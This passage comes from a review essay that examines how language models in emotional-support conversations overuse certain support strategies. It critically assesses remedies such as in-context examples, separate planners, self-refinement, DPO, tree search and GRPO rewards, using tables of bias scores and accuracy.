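As the number of examples grew, ChatGPT's preference for affirmation steadily shrank, while its preference for "others" grew until it dominated the score. Because "others" is rare in this test set, wrongly choosing it a modest number of times is enough to give it a high strength. Accuracy hardly changed between two examples and sixteen. The rise in $B$ at sixteen may reflect some extra pleasantries more than a serious loss of balance.

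Kang and colleagues' choice of examples may have contributed. They picked examples at random but avoided repeating a strategy within a prompt, so a prompt with eight examples would contain one example of the "others" strategy. That is 12.5% of the examples, about five times the strategy's share of the test set.

Kang and colleagues tried various combinations of strategies in prompts with two examples and got consistent results, so the strategies shown seemed to make hardly any difference. This counts against the idea that examples work by giving the model knowledge about strategy. If an example taught ChatGPT when to ask a question, prompts containing questions should have produced different choices from prompts containing suggestions. Perhaps the examples did something more general, such as showing how short and plain a supporter's message can be, or that every label on the list is acceptable.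 Kang and colleagues did not test these possibilities.

Other researchers' results with examples are mixed. Zhou and colleagues and Wan and colleagues used two examples, and the rows for Kang and colleagues also show results with two. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many they used alongside their results.

| Source | Model | $B$ without examples | $B$ with examples | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
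|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.47 | 1.37 | 19.84 | 17.33 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.34 | 0.81 | 7.59 | 12.61 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.22 | 1.19 | 8.13 | 12.41 |
| Kang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 1.38 | 0.86 | 13.50 | 16.98 |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 15.04 | 18.38 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2-9B | 1.33 | 2.65 | 31.31 | 20.12 |
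| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.27 | 29.79 | 8.85 |
| Wan and colleagues | LLaMA3-70B | 1.03 | 1.29 | 15.36 | 17.70 |
| Wan and colleagues | ChatGPT | 0.88 | 0.73 | 18.14 | 16.55 |

Examples lowered $B$ in six of the nine cases and raised it in three. They improved both measures in only four cases, all on the test set that Kang and colleagues built and Zhou and colleagues reused. On the other test sets, at least one measure always got worse. Nine cases are too few to show that the test set is the reason, but examples may help in fewer settings than Kang and colleagues' results suggest.

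Gemma's $B$ of 2.65 is the maximum for eight strategies, but Gemma can't have picked the same strategy every time. A model that did so would have an F1 of zero for the other seven, so its macro F1 couldn't exceed 12.5, and Gemma scored 20.12. More likely, one strategy happened never to lose a comparison. Gemma's accuracy still fell by a third, so examples hurt it, but probably not as badly as $B$ implies.

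### What the planner learns

The planner, which took about eight hours to train, produced the largest improvement. Kang and colleagues split ESConv's 1,300 dialogues into three parts, one for each stage's test set. For each part, they trained a planner on the other two, so that no planner was tested on dialogues used to train it.

They also balanced the training data, so that each strategy appeared equally often. To see why this matters, let $x$ stand for the help-seeker's background and the dialogue so far. By Bayes' rule,

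$$P(S \mid x) \propto P(x \mid S)\,P(S)$$

The term $P(S)$ is how common a strategy is in the training data, and $P(x \mid S)$ is how likely this conversation is when the supporter uses that strategy next. Predicting a supporter's next move is hard, so $P(x \mid S)$ often differs little between strategies. A planner trained on the natural mix would then tend to choose the most common strategies, which produces a high $B$. Balancing the data gives every strategy the same $P(S)$, so the planner's choice depends only on the conversation. However, the planner will then tend to overuse rare strategies such as "others".

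Some of the planner's low $B$ may therefore come from balancing the data rather than from the labels. Kang and colleagues balanced the data for all four models they tried as planners, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

| Planner | $B$ | Accuracy | Exploration | Comforting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.36 | 21.10 | 22.59 | 21.85 | 23.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 21.89 | 22.61 | 23.57 | 24.59 |
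| BERT | 0.50 | 18.02 | 18.17 | 22.68 | 19.25 |
| RoBERTa | 0.60 | 21.01 | 21.34 | 24.18 | 22.99 |

BERT and RoBERTa are older and much smaller than the other two. Kang and colleagues conclude that large language models make better planners, mainly because their $B$ is lower. The accuracy figures hardly support this, since RoBERTa scores within a tenth of a point of LLaMA2-7B and higher than it in the comforting stage.

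Wan and colleagues found the opposite order for bias. Among the models they fine-tuned to predict strategies on ESConv, LLaMA3-8B had a $B$ of 0.83, RoBERTa 0.68 and BART, another small model, 0.64. All three had an accuracy of 25 or 26, compared with 15 to 18 for ChatGPT and LLaMA3-70B with prompts alone. So two groups of researchers agree that a small trained model predicts human strategies better than a large prompted one. The evidence on bias is less consistent, since LLaMA3-8B's 0.83 is higher than the 0.73 that ChatGPT reached with two examples.

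Wan and colleagues' planner, EmoDynamiX, did better on both measures, with an accuracy of 27.70 and a $B$ of 0.45. It reads the last five messages. An emotion model describes each of the help-seeker's messages as a mixture of seven emotions, including neutral, so frustration can be represented as sadness with a little anger. Another model identifies how the messages are related, for example whether one comments or elaborates on another. EmoDynamiX then joins the emotions and the supporter's earlier strategies into a graph and predicts the next strategy from the graph and the text. When Wan and colleagues replaced the mixtures with single emotions, $B$ rose to 0.66, and when they removed the graph, it rose to 0.78. They too corrected for uneven labels, by giving mistakes on rare strategies more weight during training.

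EmoDynamiX is also biased, and often predicted suggestions where the human supporter had reflected feelings, shared an experience or offered reassurance. ChatGPT erred mostly towards reassurance, so a system that combined the two would replace that bias with a milder one towards suggestions.

### Replacing a choice without changing the model

With the planner attached, ChatGPT and LLaMA2-70B have identical scores, 21.09 and 0.36, even though one started with a $B$ of 1.38 and the other with 0.47. Guidance did not bring two different models to the same level of skill. The planner made the choices for both, so the scores belong to the planner. If Kang and colleagues had attached it to a program that answers every message with "OK", the scores would still have been 21.09 and 0.36. (Their stage results give 20.46 for ChatGPT in comforting and 21.85 for LLaMA2-70B. This looks like a slip, since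 the same planner supplied both sets of strategies.)

The planner doesn't change ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's $B$ returns to 1.38 without it. Examples don't change ChatGPT's parameters either, but ChatGPT still chooses the strategy itself, so the 0.82 measures ChatGPT's own bias, at least while the examples stay in the prompt.

Someone building a support service may not care which model is responsible if the replies are better. A planner also lets the builder exclude a strategy altogether. Wan and colleagues mention self-disclosure, which can lead a program to tell a lonely person that it feels lonely too.

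The distinction does matter if the reply doesn't follow the assigned strategy. $B$ and macro F1 can't detect this, because both are calculated from the strategy label and not from the message. Kang and colleagues suggest that when ChatGPT didn't follow an instruction to give information, the assigned strategy conflicted with the one it would have chosen. If so, failures will be most common when the planner departs from ChatGPT's usual choice, and those are the cases where the planner is supposed to reduce the bias.

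Such failures do not appear to be typical. Raters who compared replies on how well they fitted their stated strategy favoured ChatGPT with the planner in 45.8% of cases and ChatGPT alone in 25.0%. However, the planner barely brought the wording closer to what the human supporters wrote: the score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences, was 14.86 without it and 14.91 with it. ROUGE-L is a crude test, since a good reply can use quite different words, and the planner's accuracy of 21 means that it usually chose a different strategy from the human anyway.

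Zhang and colleagues used models as planners before and after training them, so their results help show whether separating the two steps helps in itself. For Qwen2.5-7B without training, giving strategy choice its own step lowered $B$ only from 2.17 to 1.92. For Llama 3.1-8B, it raised $B$ from 1.03 to 1.62 and cut accuracy from 14.09 to 7.67. After supervised fine-tuning on ESConv's labels, the planners' $B$ scores were 0.27 and 0.23. The reduction in bias therefore comes from the labelled data. A separate planner is one way to use those data, and Kang and colleagues got about the same scores by fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B to both choose strategies and write the replies.

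### Whether the contact hypothesis explains the results

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when the groups have equal status, cooperate towards common goals and have the support of authorities. According to Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, the evidence for a general effect came to look decisive with Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's 2006 review of more than 500 studies. Paluck and colleagues found only 27 studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the outcome after a delay, but these also suggested that contact usually reduces prejudice. The evidence for Allport's conditions is weaker. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered*, found that contact was no more effective when it met them, and that people changed more towards the individuals they had met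 than towards the group as a whole.

Kang and colleagues say their results fit this theory because the models improved only with outside help. But the simpler idea that new information helps predicts the same result without any reference to prejudice. The theory is useful here only if it predicts something that the simpler idea doesn't.

The analogy implies that ChatGPT treats neglected strategies, such as questions, the way a prejudiced person treats an unfamiliar group. If so, examples that show those strategies should reduce the bias more than other examples, but the strategies shown hardly mattered. It is also unclear what the unfamiliar group is, since ChatGPT favors reassurance over questions but its "contact" is with a planner.

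Contact also seems to work differently in people. The method that worked best for ChatGPT supplied only the name of a strategy. *Investigating the Influence of Intergroup Contact in Virtual Reality on Empathy* cites a meta-analysis of 54 studies in which lower anxiety and greater empathy explained more of contact's effect than greater knowledge of the other group did. *Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice* reports that giving people information without contact has had mixed results.

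Psychologists have also found that people can become less prejudiced without outside contact. Richard Crisp and Rhiannon Turner proposed that imagining a pleasant meeting with a member of another group improves attitudes towards that group, and experiments have supported this for several groups. Imagined contact therefore tends to reduce prejudice through thinking alone, whereas Kang and colleagues write that thinking alone can deepen a model's bias just as it can a person's.

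Unlike the idea that new information helps, the theory predicts that unpleasant contact should make bias worse. Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tested this with social prejudice in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*. They asked three models questions such as whether to collaborate with deaf students on a project. Some prompts first described admiring such students in class, and others described finding them distracting. They counted an answer as biased if it turned the group away.

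| Model | Biased answers, no contact (%) | After positive contact (%) | After negative contact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 27.47 | 18.79 | 37.95 |
| Tulu | 9.97 | 4.28 | 14.19 |
| NousHermes | 32.44 | 17.48 | 42.81 |

All three models moved in the direction the theory predicts, but they would also have done so if they were just agreeing with the opinion in the prompt, as language models often do. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions asked for "likely" or "unlikely", or "mostly" or "rarely", instead of yes or no. Nearly all of those scores were close to 50%, whatever the contact. A model that always gave the same answer would score exactly 50%, because half the prompts asked about including people and half about excluding them.

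Kang and colleagues didn't test the equivalent of negative contact, such as examples from bad supporters. Those examples would presumably make ChatGPT's choices worse, but we can expect that without a theory of prejudice. The contact hypothesis provides a name for the results on strategy preference bias but explains very little about them.

### Whether models can correct themselves

Kang and colleagues conclude that models can't reduce the bias on their own. Three other groups have since tried the same two kinds of refinement on newer models. The table puts all the results for eight strategies in order of the starting $B$:

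| Source | Model | Starting $B$ | Direct-Refine | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.47 | 1.20 | 1.75 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.34 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.22 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.17 | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| Kang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 1.38 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2-9B | 1.33 | 2.55 | 2.47 |
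| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 1.03 | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| Kang and colleagues | LLaMA2-70B | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Refinement lowered $B$ whenever the starting score was above 2 and raised it whenever the score was below 1.4. No starting scores fell between those values. Kang and colleagues happened to test two models from the lower group, so they saw only increases. Zhou and colleagues, whose models were both in the upper group, note that their result differs slightly from the earlier one.

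The model alone doesn't determine whether refinement increases or reduces the skew. Llama 3.1-8B appears three times, and its starting scores range from 1.03 to 2.34 because the researchers used different test sets and prompts. After refinement, its scores all lie between 1.35 and 1.72, and Qwen's lie between 1.16 and 1.75. Revision seems to move models towards a typical level of skew, whether they start above or below it.

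A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose there are only two strategies, and that revision turns 30% of questions into reassurance and 10% of reassurances into questions. If $r$ is the share of reassurance before revision, the share afterwards is

$$r' = 0.9\,r + 0.3\,(1 - r)$$

After one revision, a model that reassures 95% of the time drops to 87%, while one that reassures 50% of the time rises to 60%. With repeated revision, both end up at 75%. On this account, ChatGPT started below the level at which it would settle, which would explain why Kang and colleagues saw its favourite strategies increase with every round.

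The behavior of $B$ near its maximum might explain part of the pattern. Scores above 2 are close to the maximum of 2.65, where $B$ is unstable and has much more room to fall than to rise, so almost any change to the prompt might have lowered them. Examples lowered all three of the high starting scores on which researchers tried them. The ExTES experiments of Zhou and colleagues had sixteen strategies and a maximum score of 3.87. Scores there began at 3.87 and 3.85 and stayed above 3.8 with refinement and with examples. Scores that stay this close to the maximum can't show whether either method worked.

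The models were still poor at choosing strategies after refinement lowered $B$. In the four cases where $B$ fell, accuracy after refinement was between 9.45 and 13.36, while guessing strategies in the proportions humans use them scores 12.5. Three of the four had started lower, and refinement improved them, but only from a nearly fixed choice to a roughly random one. In the fourth, Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, accuracy fell from 19.84 to 12.70 with Direct-Refine and 11.77 with Self-Refine.

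So models can sometimes reduce the bias by themselves, as measured by $B$, but asking a model to improve its reply doesn't reliably lead to better-chosen strategies. The wording of the request may partly explain this. Kang and colleagues describe Direct-Refine as revising a reply "to incorporate emotional support elements", which a model could easily follow by adding reassurance. The prompt they print is more neutral, but it doesn't tell ChatGPT that it reassures too often or asks too few questions.

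More specific instructions have reduced social bias in language models. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned each of five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice into a three-step procedure. In one, the model checks its answer for a stereotype, considers why the stereotype may be wrong and replaces it with something neutral or based on evidence. They compared their methods with eleven existing ones on five tests of social bias, using Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B. On all three models, the two best methods by average rank used guided revision, with or without extra training. Training without revision helped less, and less consistently.

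One of the five procedures is based on the contact hypothesis. The model recalls a good experience with a member of the group and uses it to question the stereotype. On Llama 3.1-8B, this procedure was among the best, but all five performed so similarly that the idea of contact can't have been the important part.

People wrote these procedures, so the model did not correct itself entirely on its own in guided revision. But it found the fault in each answer and wrote the replacement, which counts against the view that a model's own revision can only deepen its bias.

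It may be harder to do the same for support strategies. A stereotype is visible in a single answer, whereas any one of ChatGPT's reassuring replies might be a good choice. The problem is that it chose reassurance in 64% of turns, and a prompt that contains one conversation doesn't include the others. Someone would have to give the model that figure, or an instruction based on it, and Kang and colleagues would count that as outside help.

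## The case for training on comparisons and uncertainty

Training data can correct a model's tendency to reassure too often, without a written instruction. But according to Zhao and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies only one correct strategy and reply for each turn, so the model learns what the supporter did but not why another strategy would have been worse.

Suppose a human supporter asked a question at a point where the model gave reassurance a probability of 60% and suggestions 5%. An SFT step raises the model's score for asking a question and lowers its score for every other strategy in proportion to that strategy's current probability. It therefore lowers the score for reassurance twelve times as much as the score for suggestions, even if reassurance was a decent second choice and a suggestion would have been terrible.

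ESConv has one label per message and rarely repeats a situation, so the model has to infer the second-best strategy from conversations that are only roughly similar. With unlimited data, single labels would be enough. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people use each strategy in a given situation, so a good second choice would show up as a strategy that many supporters chose.

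Zhao et al. and Zhang et al. therefore train on pairs of better and worse outputs. Zhou et al. instead sample a model's answer to the same turn several times and vary its reward with how often it agrees with the human.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, called the reference model. For any output, let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. If $r_w$ belongs to the better output and $r_l$ to the worse one, the loss for the pair is

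$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l) = -\log \frac{r_w^{\beta}}{r_w^{\beta} + r_l^{\beta}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change from the reference model affects the loss. The fraction on the right is the Bradley-Terry formula again, the same one that the bias score $B$ uses, with $r^\beta$ as the strength of each output.

Suppose a question is better than reassurance at some point in a conversation, and the reference model gives the question a probability of 0.2 and reassurance 0.6. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training moves the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, then $r_w = 2$ and $r_l = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the fraction is two thirds and the loss falls to 0.41. Each training step raises the score for a question, lowers the score for reassurance by the same amount, and does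 not change the scores for the other six strategies.

### Searching through simulated conversations

ExTES has only one reply per turn, so Zhao and colleagues had to generate the alternatives. Their method, Chain-of-Strategy Optimization (CSO), uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a conversation and focuses on the promising ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the help-seeker, the supporter, a psychologist who rated the available strategies from 0 to 10, and a judge who scored the replies.

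Each node in the tree is a strategy with the reply that carries it out. To decide where to look next, the search starts at the top of the tree and moves down to whichever node $S$ has the highest value of

$$Q(S) + P(S)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(\text{parent})}}{N(S) + 1}$$

Here $Q$ is the node's average reward so far, $N$ is the number of visits, and $P$ is the psychologist's rating converted into a probability. The second term shrinks as a node is visited more, so the search also tries strategies it has visited less often. A strategy rated 9 starts with about seven times the probability of one rated 7.

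At the chosen node, the supporter writes a reply and the help-seeker answers it. The search then plays the conversation forward for a few turns, always using the highest-rated strategy, and the judge scores each supporter reply from 0 to 4 on empathy ($E$), information ($I$), resemblance to a human ($H$) and strategy ($S$). The reward is

$$R = \frac{E + I + H + 7S}{10} - 3$$

and the search averages it into the $Q$ of every node on the path. A strategy's value therefore depends partly on how the conversation goes afterwards.

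Strategy has seven tenths of the weight, so a reply that scores 4 on strategy and 3 on everything else gets a $Q$ of 0.7, while the reverse gets 0.3. Zhao and colleagues kept complete conversations in which every supporter turn had a $Q$ above 0.5, and paired each of those turns with alternatives from the same point in the conversation that scored below 0.5.

The judge's instructions do not fit single replies very well. A reply must use "numerous" strategies to score 4 for strategy, and make many suggestions, all effective, to score 4 for information. These criteria favour long replies that do several things at once. The preferred replies average 29.4 words, compared with 23.2 for the rejected ones.

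The search turned 100 ExTES conversations into 423, with 3,113 preferred replies and 8,157 rejected ones. Zhao and colleagues call this dataset ESC-Pro. When people compared 100 of the pairs, they rated the preferred reply better on strategy in 61% of judgements and the rejected one better in 15%. The result for empathy was closer, at 46% to 33%.

One pair in Zhao and colleagues' paper comes from a conversation with a woman who is separating from her husband. The supporter has already given five replies labelled as validation or empathy when the woman asks for advice on how to start healing. The preferred reply is a long affirmation that mentions self-care, friends and a therapist but ends by telling her that she is stronger than she realizes. One of the rejected replies asks what small step she could take this week. Training on this pair, at least, would push the model towards strategy preference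 bias.

Zhao and colleagues' results also cannot show whether the models learned to ask more questions. The researchers merged the ExTES strategies into eight and put "clarification", the strategy closest to asking a question, under emotional validation. As a result, "What happened?" and "That must be hard" can get the same label.

The table gives their main results. LoRA is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters.

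| Model | Fine-tuning | $B$ before | $B$ with SFT | $B$ with CSO | Accuracy before | Accuracy with SFT | Accuracy with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Full | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 | 29.79 | 30.28 | 33.11 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | LoRA | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 | 29.79 | 31.25 | 34.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 2.47 | 2.34 | 1.92 | 19.84 | 21.73 | 28.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 19.84 | 21.54 | 23.16 |
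| Gemma 2-9B | Full | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 31.31 | 32.52 | 35.61 |
| Gemma 2-9B | LoRA | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.23 | 31.31 | 31.40 | 35.77 |

CSO had the best accuracy in all six cases, beating SFT by 1.6 to 7 points. The results for bias are less impressive. Llama's $B$ fell from 2.65 to 1.11, but 2.65 is the maximum for eight strategies, where $B$ is unreliable. Compared with the original Llama, CSO lowered $B$ by only 0.07. On fully fine-tuned Gemma, it raised $B$ to 1.54, above both SFT and the original model. Qwen improved the most, but its $B$ was still near 2.

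To find out whether the search was worth the trouble, Zhao and colleagues replaced the low-scoring alternatives with replies that used a randomly chosen strategy. These are the results with LoRA:

| Model | $B$, SFT | $B$, random alternatives | $B$, searched alternatives | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.65 | 2.65 | 1.11 | 31.25 | 31.79 | 34.51 |
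| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.45 | 2.19 | 2.09 | 21.54 | 22.89 | 23.16 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 1.55 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 31.40 | 29.86 | 35.77 |

The searched alternatives clearly improved accuracy on Llama and Gemma. Random alternatives reduced bias as much on Gemma and nearly as much on Qwen, and the large difference on Llama again involves a score at the ceiling. Carefully chosen bad examples therefore seem to improve a model's choice of strategy, but there is little sign that they reduce bias more than random ones do.

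The examples may not need to come in pairs. Zhao and colleagues also tried KTO, which trains on single outputs marked as good or bad. They split the ESC-Pro pairs to use it, and it gave a lower $B$ than DPO in five of the six settings. On fully fine-tuned Gemma, the exception above, KTO reached a $B$ of 0.81 and an accuracy of 39.73, the best result on both measures for any model they trained. This supports the idea that models benefit from seeing bad replies, but gives weaker support to the idea that they must see a better and a worse reply side by side to learn the trade-off.

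Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* that comparing replies one turn at a time gives too little credit to earlier choices. A question in the second turn may not help until the sixth. They run a similar search, again with a four-part score, but train on whole stretches of conversation. In the idealised version of their method, the model chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to the total reward of the endings that the search can reach through it. If the rewards add up to 4 for endings that follow a question and 6 for those that follow reassurance, the model should ask a question 40% of the time. DPO, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the better option and lowering that of the worse one. Choosing strategies in proportion to reward should preserve variety, although a strategy's total also grows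 with the number of endings the search happened to explore.

Zou and colleagues found that their model used all eight strategies throughout a conversation, in a pattern similar to the human one. They do not report $B$ in their main results. Their accuracy of 63.58 on ESConv is hard to compare with other results because they tested on dialogues expanded from the dataset. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 55.20 on the same test, more than twice what most trained models reach on the standard test.

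### Separating the strategy from the reply

Zhang and colleagues agree that models should learn from comparisons, but they think that pairs of complete outputs mix up the choice of strategy with its wording. For the help-seeker who buys drink for a friend, a question suits the moment, but "Why do you keep buying it for him?" sounds like an accusation. If training rejects the whole output, the model may learn to avoid questions instead of learning to ask them more kindly.

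The mathematics of DPO complicates this explanation. Let $c$ be the conversation, $s$ the strategy and $a$ the reply. The probability of a complete output splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(s, a \mid c) = \log \pi(s \mid c) + \log \pi(a \mid c, s)$$

If the better and worse outputs use the same strategy, $\log \pi(s \mid c)$ cancels out of the comparison, so the pair has no direct effect on the choice of strategy. Comparisons could still harm that choice if the two outputs use different strategies that both suit the moment, or if training on the wording changes the choice of strategy, since the same parameters produce both. When the worse output combines a bad strategy with a good reply, the loss makes good wording less likely.

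The harm appears in experiments, however it arises. Zhang and colleagues first trained a single model on the clearest pairs, where the rejected output was bad in both respects, and then added the mixed pairs. The last row shows results for DecoupledESC, their two-model system.

| Rejected outputs | Qwen $B$ | Qwen accuracy | Llama $B$ | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad strategy with bad reply | 0.26 | 21.69 | 0.22 | 21.76 |
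| The same, plus good strategy with bad reply | 0.30 | 18.76 | 0.29 | 19.71 |
| The same, plus bad strategy with good reply | 0.29 | 18.63 | 0.22 | 21.07 |
| All three kinds | 0.30 | 18.97 | 0.28 | 19.89 |
| DecoupledESC | 0.22 | 21.77 | 0.15 | 22.94 |

Adding replies that carried out a good strategy badly lowered both models' accuracy by two or three points. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the comparison between the last two rows, where separate training lowers $B$ from 0.30 to 0.22 on Qwen and from 0.28 to 0.15 on Llama. But a single model trained only on the clear pairs achieves about half of that reduction, and on Qwen its accuracy is practically the same as the two-model system's. Much of the benefit therefore comes from cleaner data, which doesn't require a second model.

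These differences are also small. One model's $B$ ranged from 0.28 to 0.48 across Zhang and colleagues' samples of 500 turns, so the gap of 0.08 on Qwen might not hold on a different test set. The result on Llama is more convincing because the gap is larger and accuracy also rose by three points. In both cases, DPO had little bias left to remove because fine-tuning on ESConv's labels had already lowered the planners' $B$ to 0.27 and 0.23.

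Zhang and colleagues built their pairs by using fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama to respond to ESConv conversations, then comparing the results with what the human supporters wrote. Three psychologists labelled examples of common errors, and a language model given those examples sorted the outputs. Unsuitable strategies went into the planner's training data, which has 21,370 pairs. The writer's data has 11,887 pairs, in which the rejected reply lacks empathy, gives advice too early or sounds like a template.

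In one of the planner's pairs, a person who can't get out of bed for work asks whether the supporter does anything to stay motivated. The human supporter used self-disclosure, while the model chose to ask a question. The model's choice was a mistake because it didn't answer what the person had asked.

Most of the pairs are probably less clear-cut. The training conversations contain 14,763 supporter messages, and the planner's data has 10,651 pairs for Qwen and 10,719 for Llama. If each message produced at most one pair, Qwen chose an unsuitable strategy 72% of the time and Llama 73%. That is about how often these models should differ from the crowdworker, given their weighted accuracy scores of around 25. So "unsuitable" seems to mean little more than "not what the crowdworker did", and the planner's pairs depend on the same single label per turn that made SFT look inadequate.

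The pairs add a record of the model's own habits. If the model often asks questions where people reassured, questions will often be the rejected strategy, and training will make the model ask fewer of them. The pairs record the same mismatches that $B$ counts, and DPO fits them with the same formula used to compute $B$. The method is almost built to lower $B$, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence than the drop in $B$ that the planner chooses well.

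Separate training has another advantage that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. In the writer's data, the preferred replies average 125 characters and the rejected ones 84, so a model could do fairly well by learning to write longer replies. A planner outputs only the name of a strategy, so reply length can't influence what it learns.

The weak point is the connection between the two models. None of the error types in the writer's data is a failure to carry out the assigned strategy, so the comparisons do not directly train the writer to follow the planner's choice. *EmoTrace* (2026) objects more broadly that DecoupledESC and similar methods train replies on general preferences without requiring them to follow a detailed plan fixed in advance.

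### Rewarding consistency and variety

Zhou and colleagues, who don't use pairs, argue that a model's rewards should depend on how well it already knows which strategy to use. To measure this, they prompt the model ten times for the same turn, each time with a different worked example, and count how often it picks the human's strategy. The turn is "highly known" if all ten answers match the human's strategy, "weakly known" if only some do, and "unknown" if none do.

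After SFT, they train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same conversation, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Let $c$ be the share of the sampled answers that match the human, and $e$ the entropy of the strategies chosen, which is 0 when they are all the same. With eight strategies, the reward is

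$$r = c + \begin{cases} 1 - e/\log 8 & \text{if highly or weakly known} \\ e/\log 8 & \text{if unknown} \end{cases}$$

minus a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model thus earns more for consistency where it sometimes agrees with the human, and more for variety where it never does.

Suppose that the human asked a question. The table shows what different sets of ten answers would earn, leaving out the penalty.

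| The model's ten choices | $c$ | Category | $e/\log 8$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 1.0 | Highly known | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 questions, 5 reassurances, 1 suggestion | 0.4 | Weakly known | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 1 question, 9 reassurances | 0.1 | Weakly known | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 5 reassurances, 3 suggestions, 2 of information | 0 | Unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 reassurances | 0 | Unknown | 0 | 0 |

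A model that only reassures receives zero reward, which creates an incentive to try another strategy. Asking one question and reassuring nine times raises the reward to 0.94, but the incentive to ask more is then much weaker. Asking four questions out of ten earns almost exactly the same reward, because the formula rewards consistency even when the consistent answer is wrong.

The formula must also be incomplete. Both $c$ and $e$ describe the ten answers together, so every reply to the same conversation would get the same reward, apart from the penalty. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Presumably the program also scores the strategy in each reply, but Zhou and colleagues' equations leave this out.

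Their results compare the method with SFT and with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only a correct strategy and the right format.

| Model | Dataset | $B$, SFT | $B$, ordinary GRPO | $B$, Zhou and colleagues' reward | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, Zhou and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ESConv | 1.79 | 1.73 | 1.12 | 22.10 | 26.26 | 26.16 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | ESConv | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.03 | 21.79 | 22.69 | 24.27 |
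| Qwen2.5-7B | ExTES | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 40.48 | 45.96 | 47.51 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | ExTES | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 41.34 | 45.83 | 48.79 |

The Qwen result on ESConv is the clearest evidence for the method. Bias was about a third lower than with ordinary GRPO, and accuracy stayed the same, so the model did not reduce bias by guessing. On ExTES, the extra reduction in bias was only 0.01 or 0.02.

Ordinary GRPO hardly changed the bias on ESConv, as one would expect if training can only reward strategies that the model tries. A model that asks a question 2% of the time will produce no questions in about 82% of groups of ten. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows a related problem in a small artificial task with three equally correct answers. GRPO settled on one answer even when the model initially used all three equally, because whichever answer came up more often received more reinforcement.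 A bonus for variety counteracts this.

Even with the bonus, the models are quite biased. Choosing all eight strategies equally often would give a $B$ of about 0.91 on the same test set, which is lower than the $B$ of either of Zhou and colleagues' models. The planner that Kang and colleagues trained on balanced data reached 0.36 there, with an accuracy of 21.09. Zhou and colleagues' models are more accurate, but their accuracy may be slightly inflated. Zhou and colleagues trained on the standard ESConv training set and tested on Kang and colleagues' samples, which come from all parts of ESConv, and they do not mention removing the overlap.

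Zhou and colleagues also ran SFT on the weakly known turns alone, without reinforcement learning, and reduced bias nearly as much. Qwen's $B$ fell from 1.79 to 1.22 and Llama's from 1.30 to 1.11, although accuracy also fell, by 1.2 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Llama. They conclude that weakly known turns are especially useful for reducing bias, but the improvement may come from which turns were left out. If a model usually reassures, the turns where all ten answers match the human will mostly be turns where the human reassured. Leaving them out removes many examples of the strategy the model uses most, much as Kang and colleagues did when they balanced their training data.

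### Whether the bias comes from pretraining

Zhou and colleagues trace the bias to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and consider uneven fine-tuning data only part of the problem. They think a model is confident about strategies it knows well and falls back on them in other situations. Their categories come from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which applied them to factual questions such as where Benedict is located. A model that never gives the correct answer, Hubbard County, probably doesn't know it.

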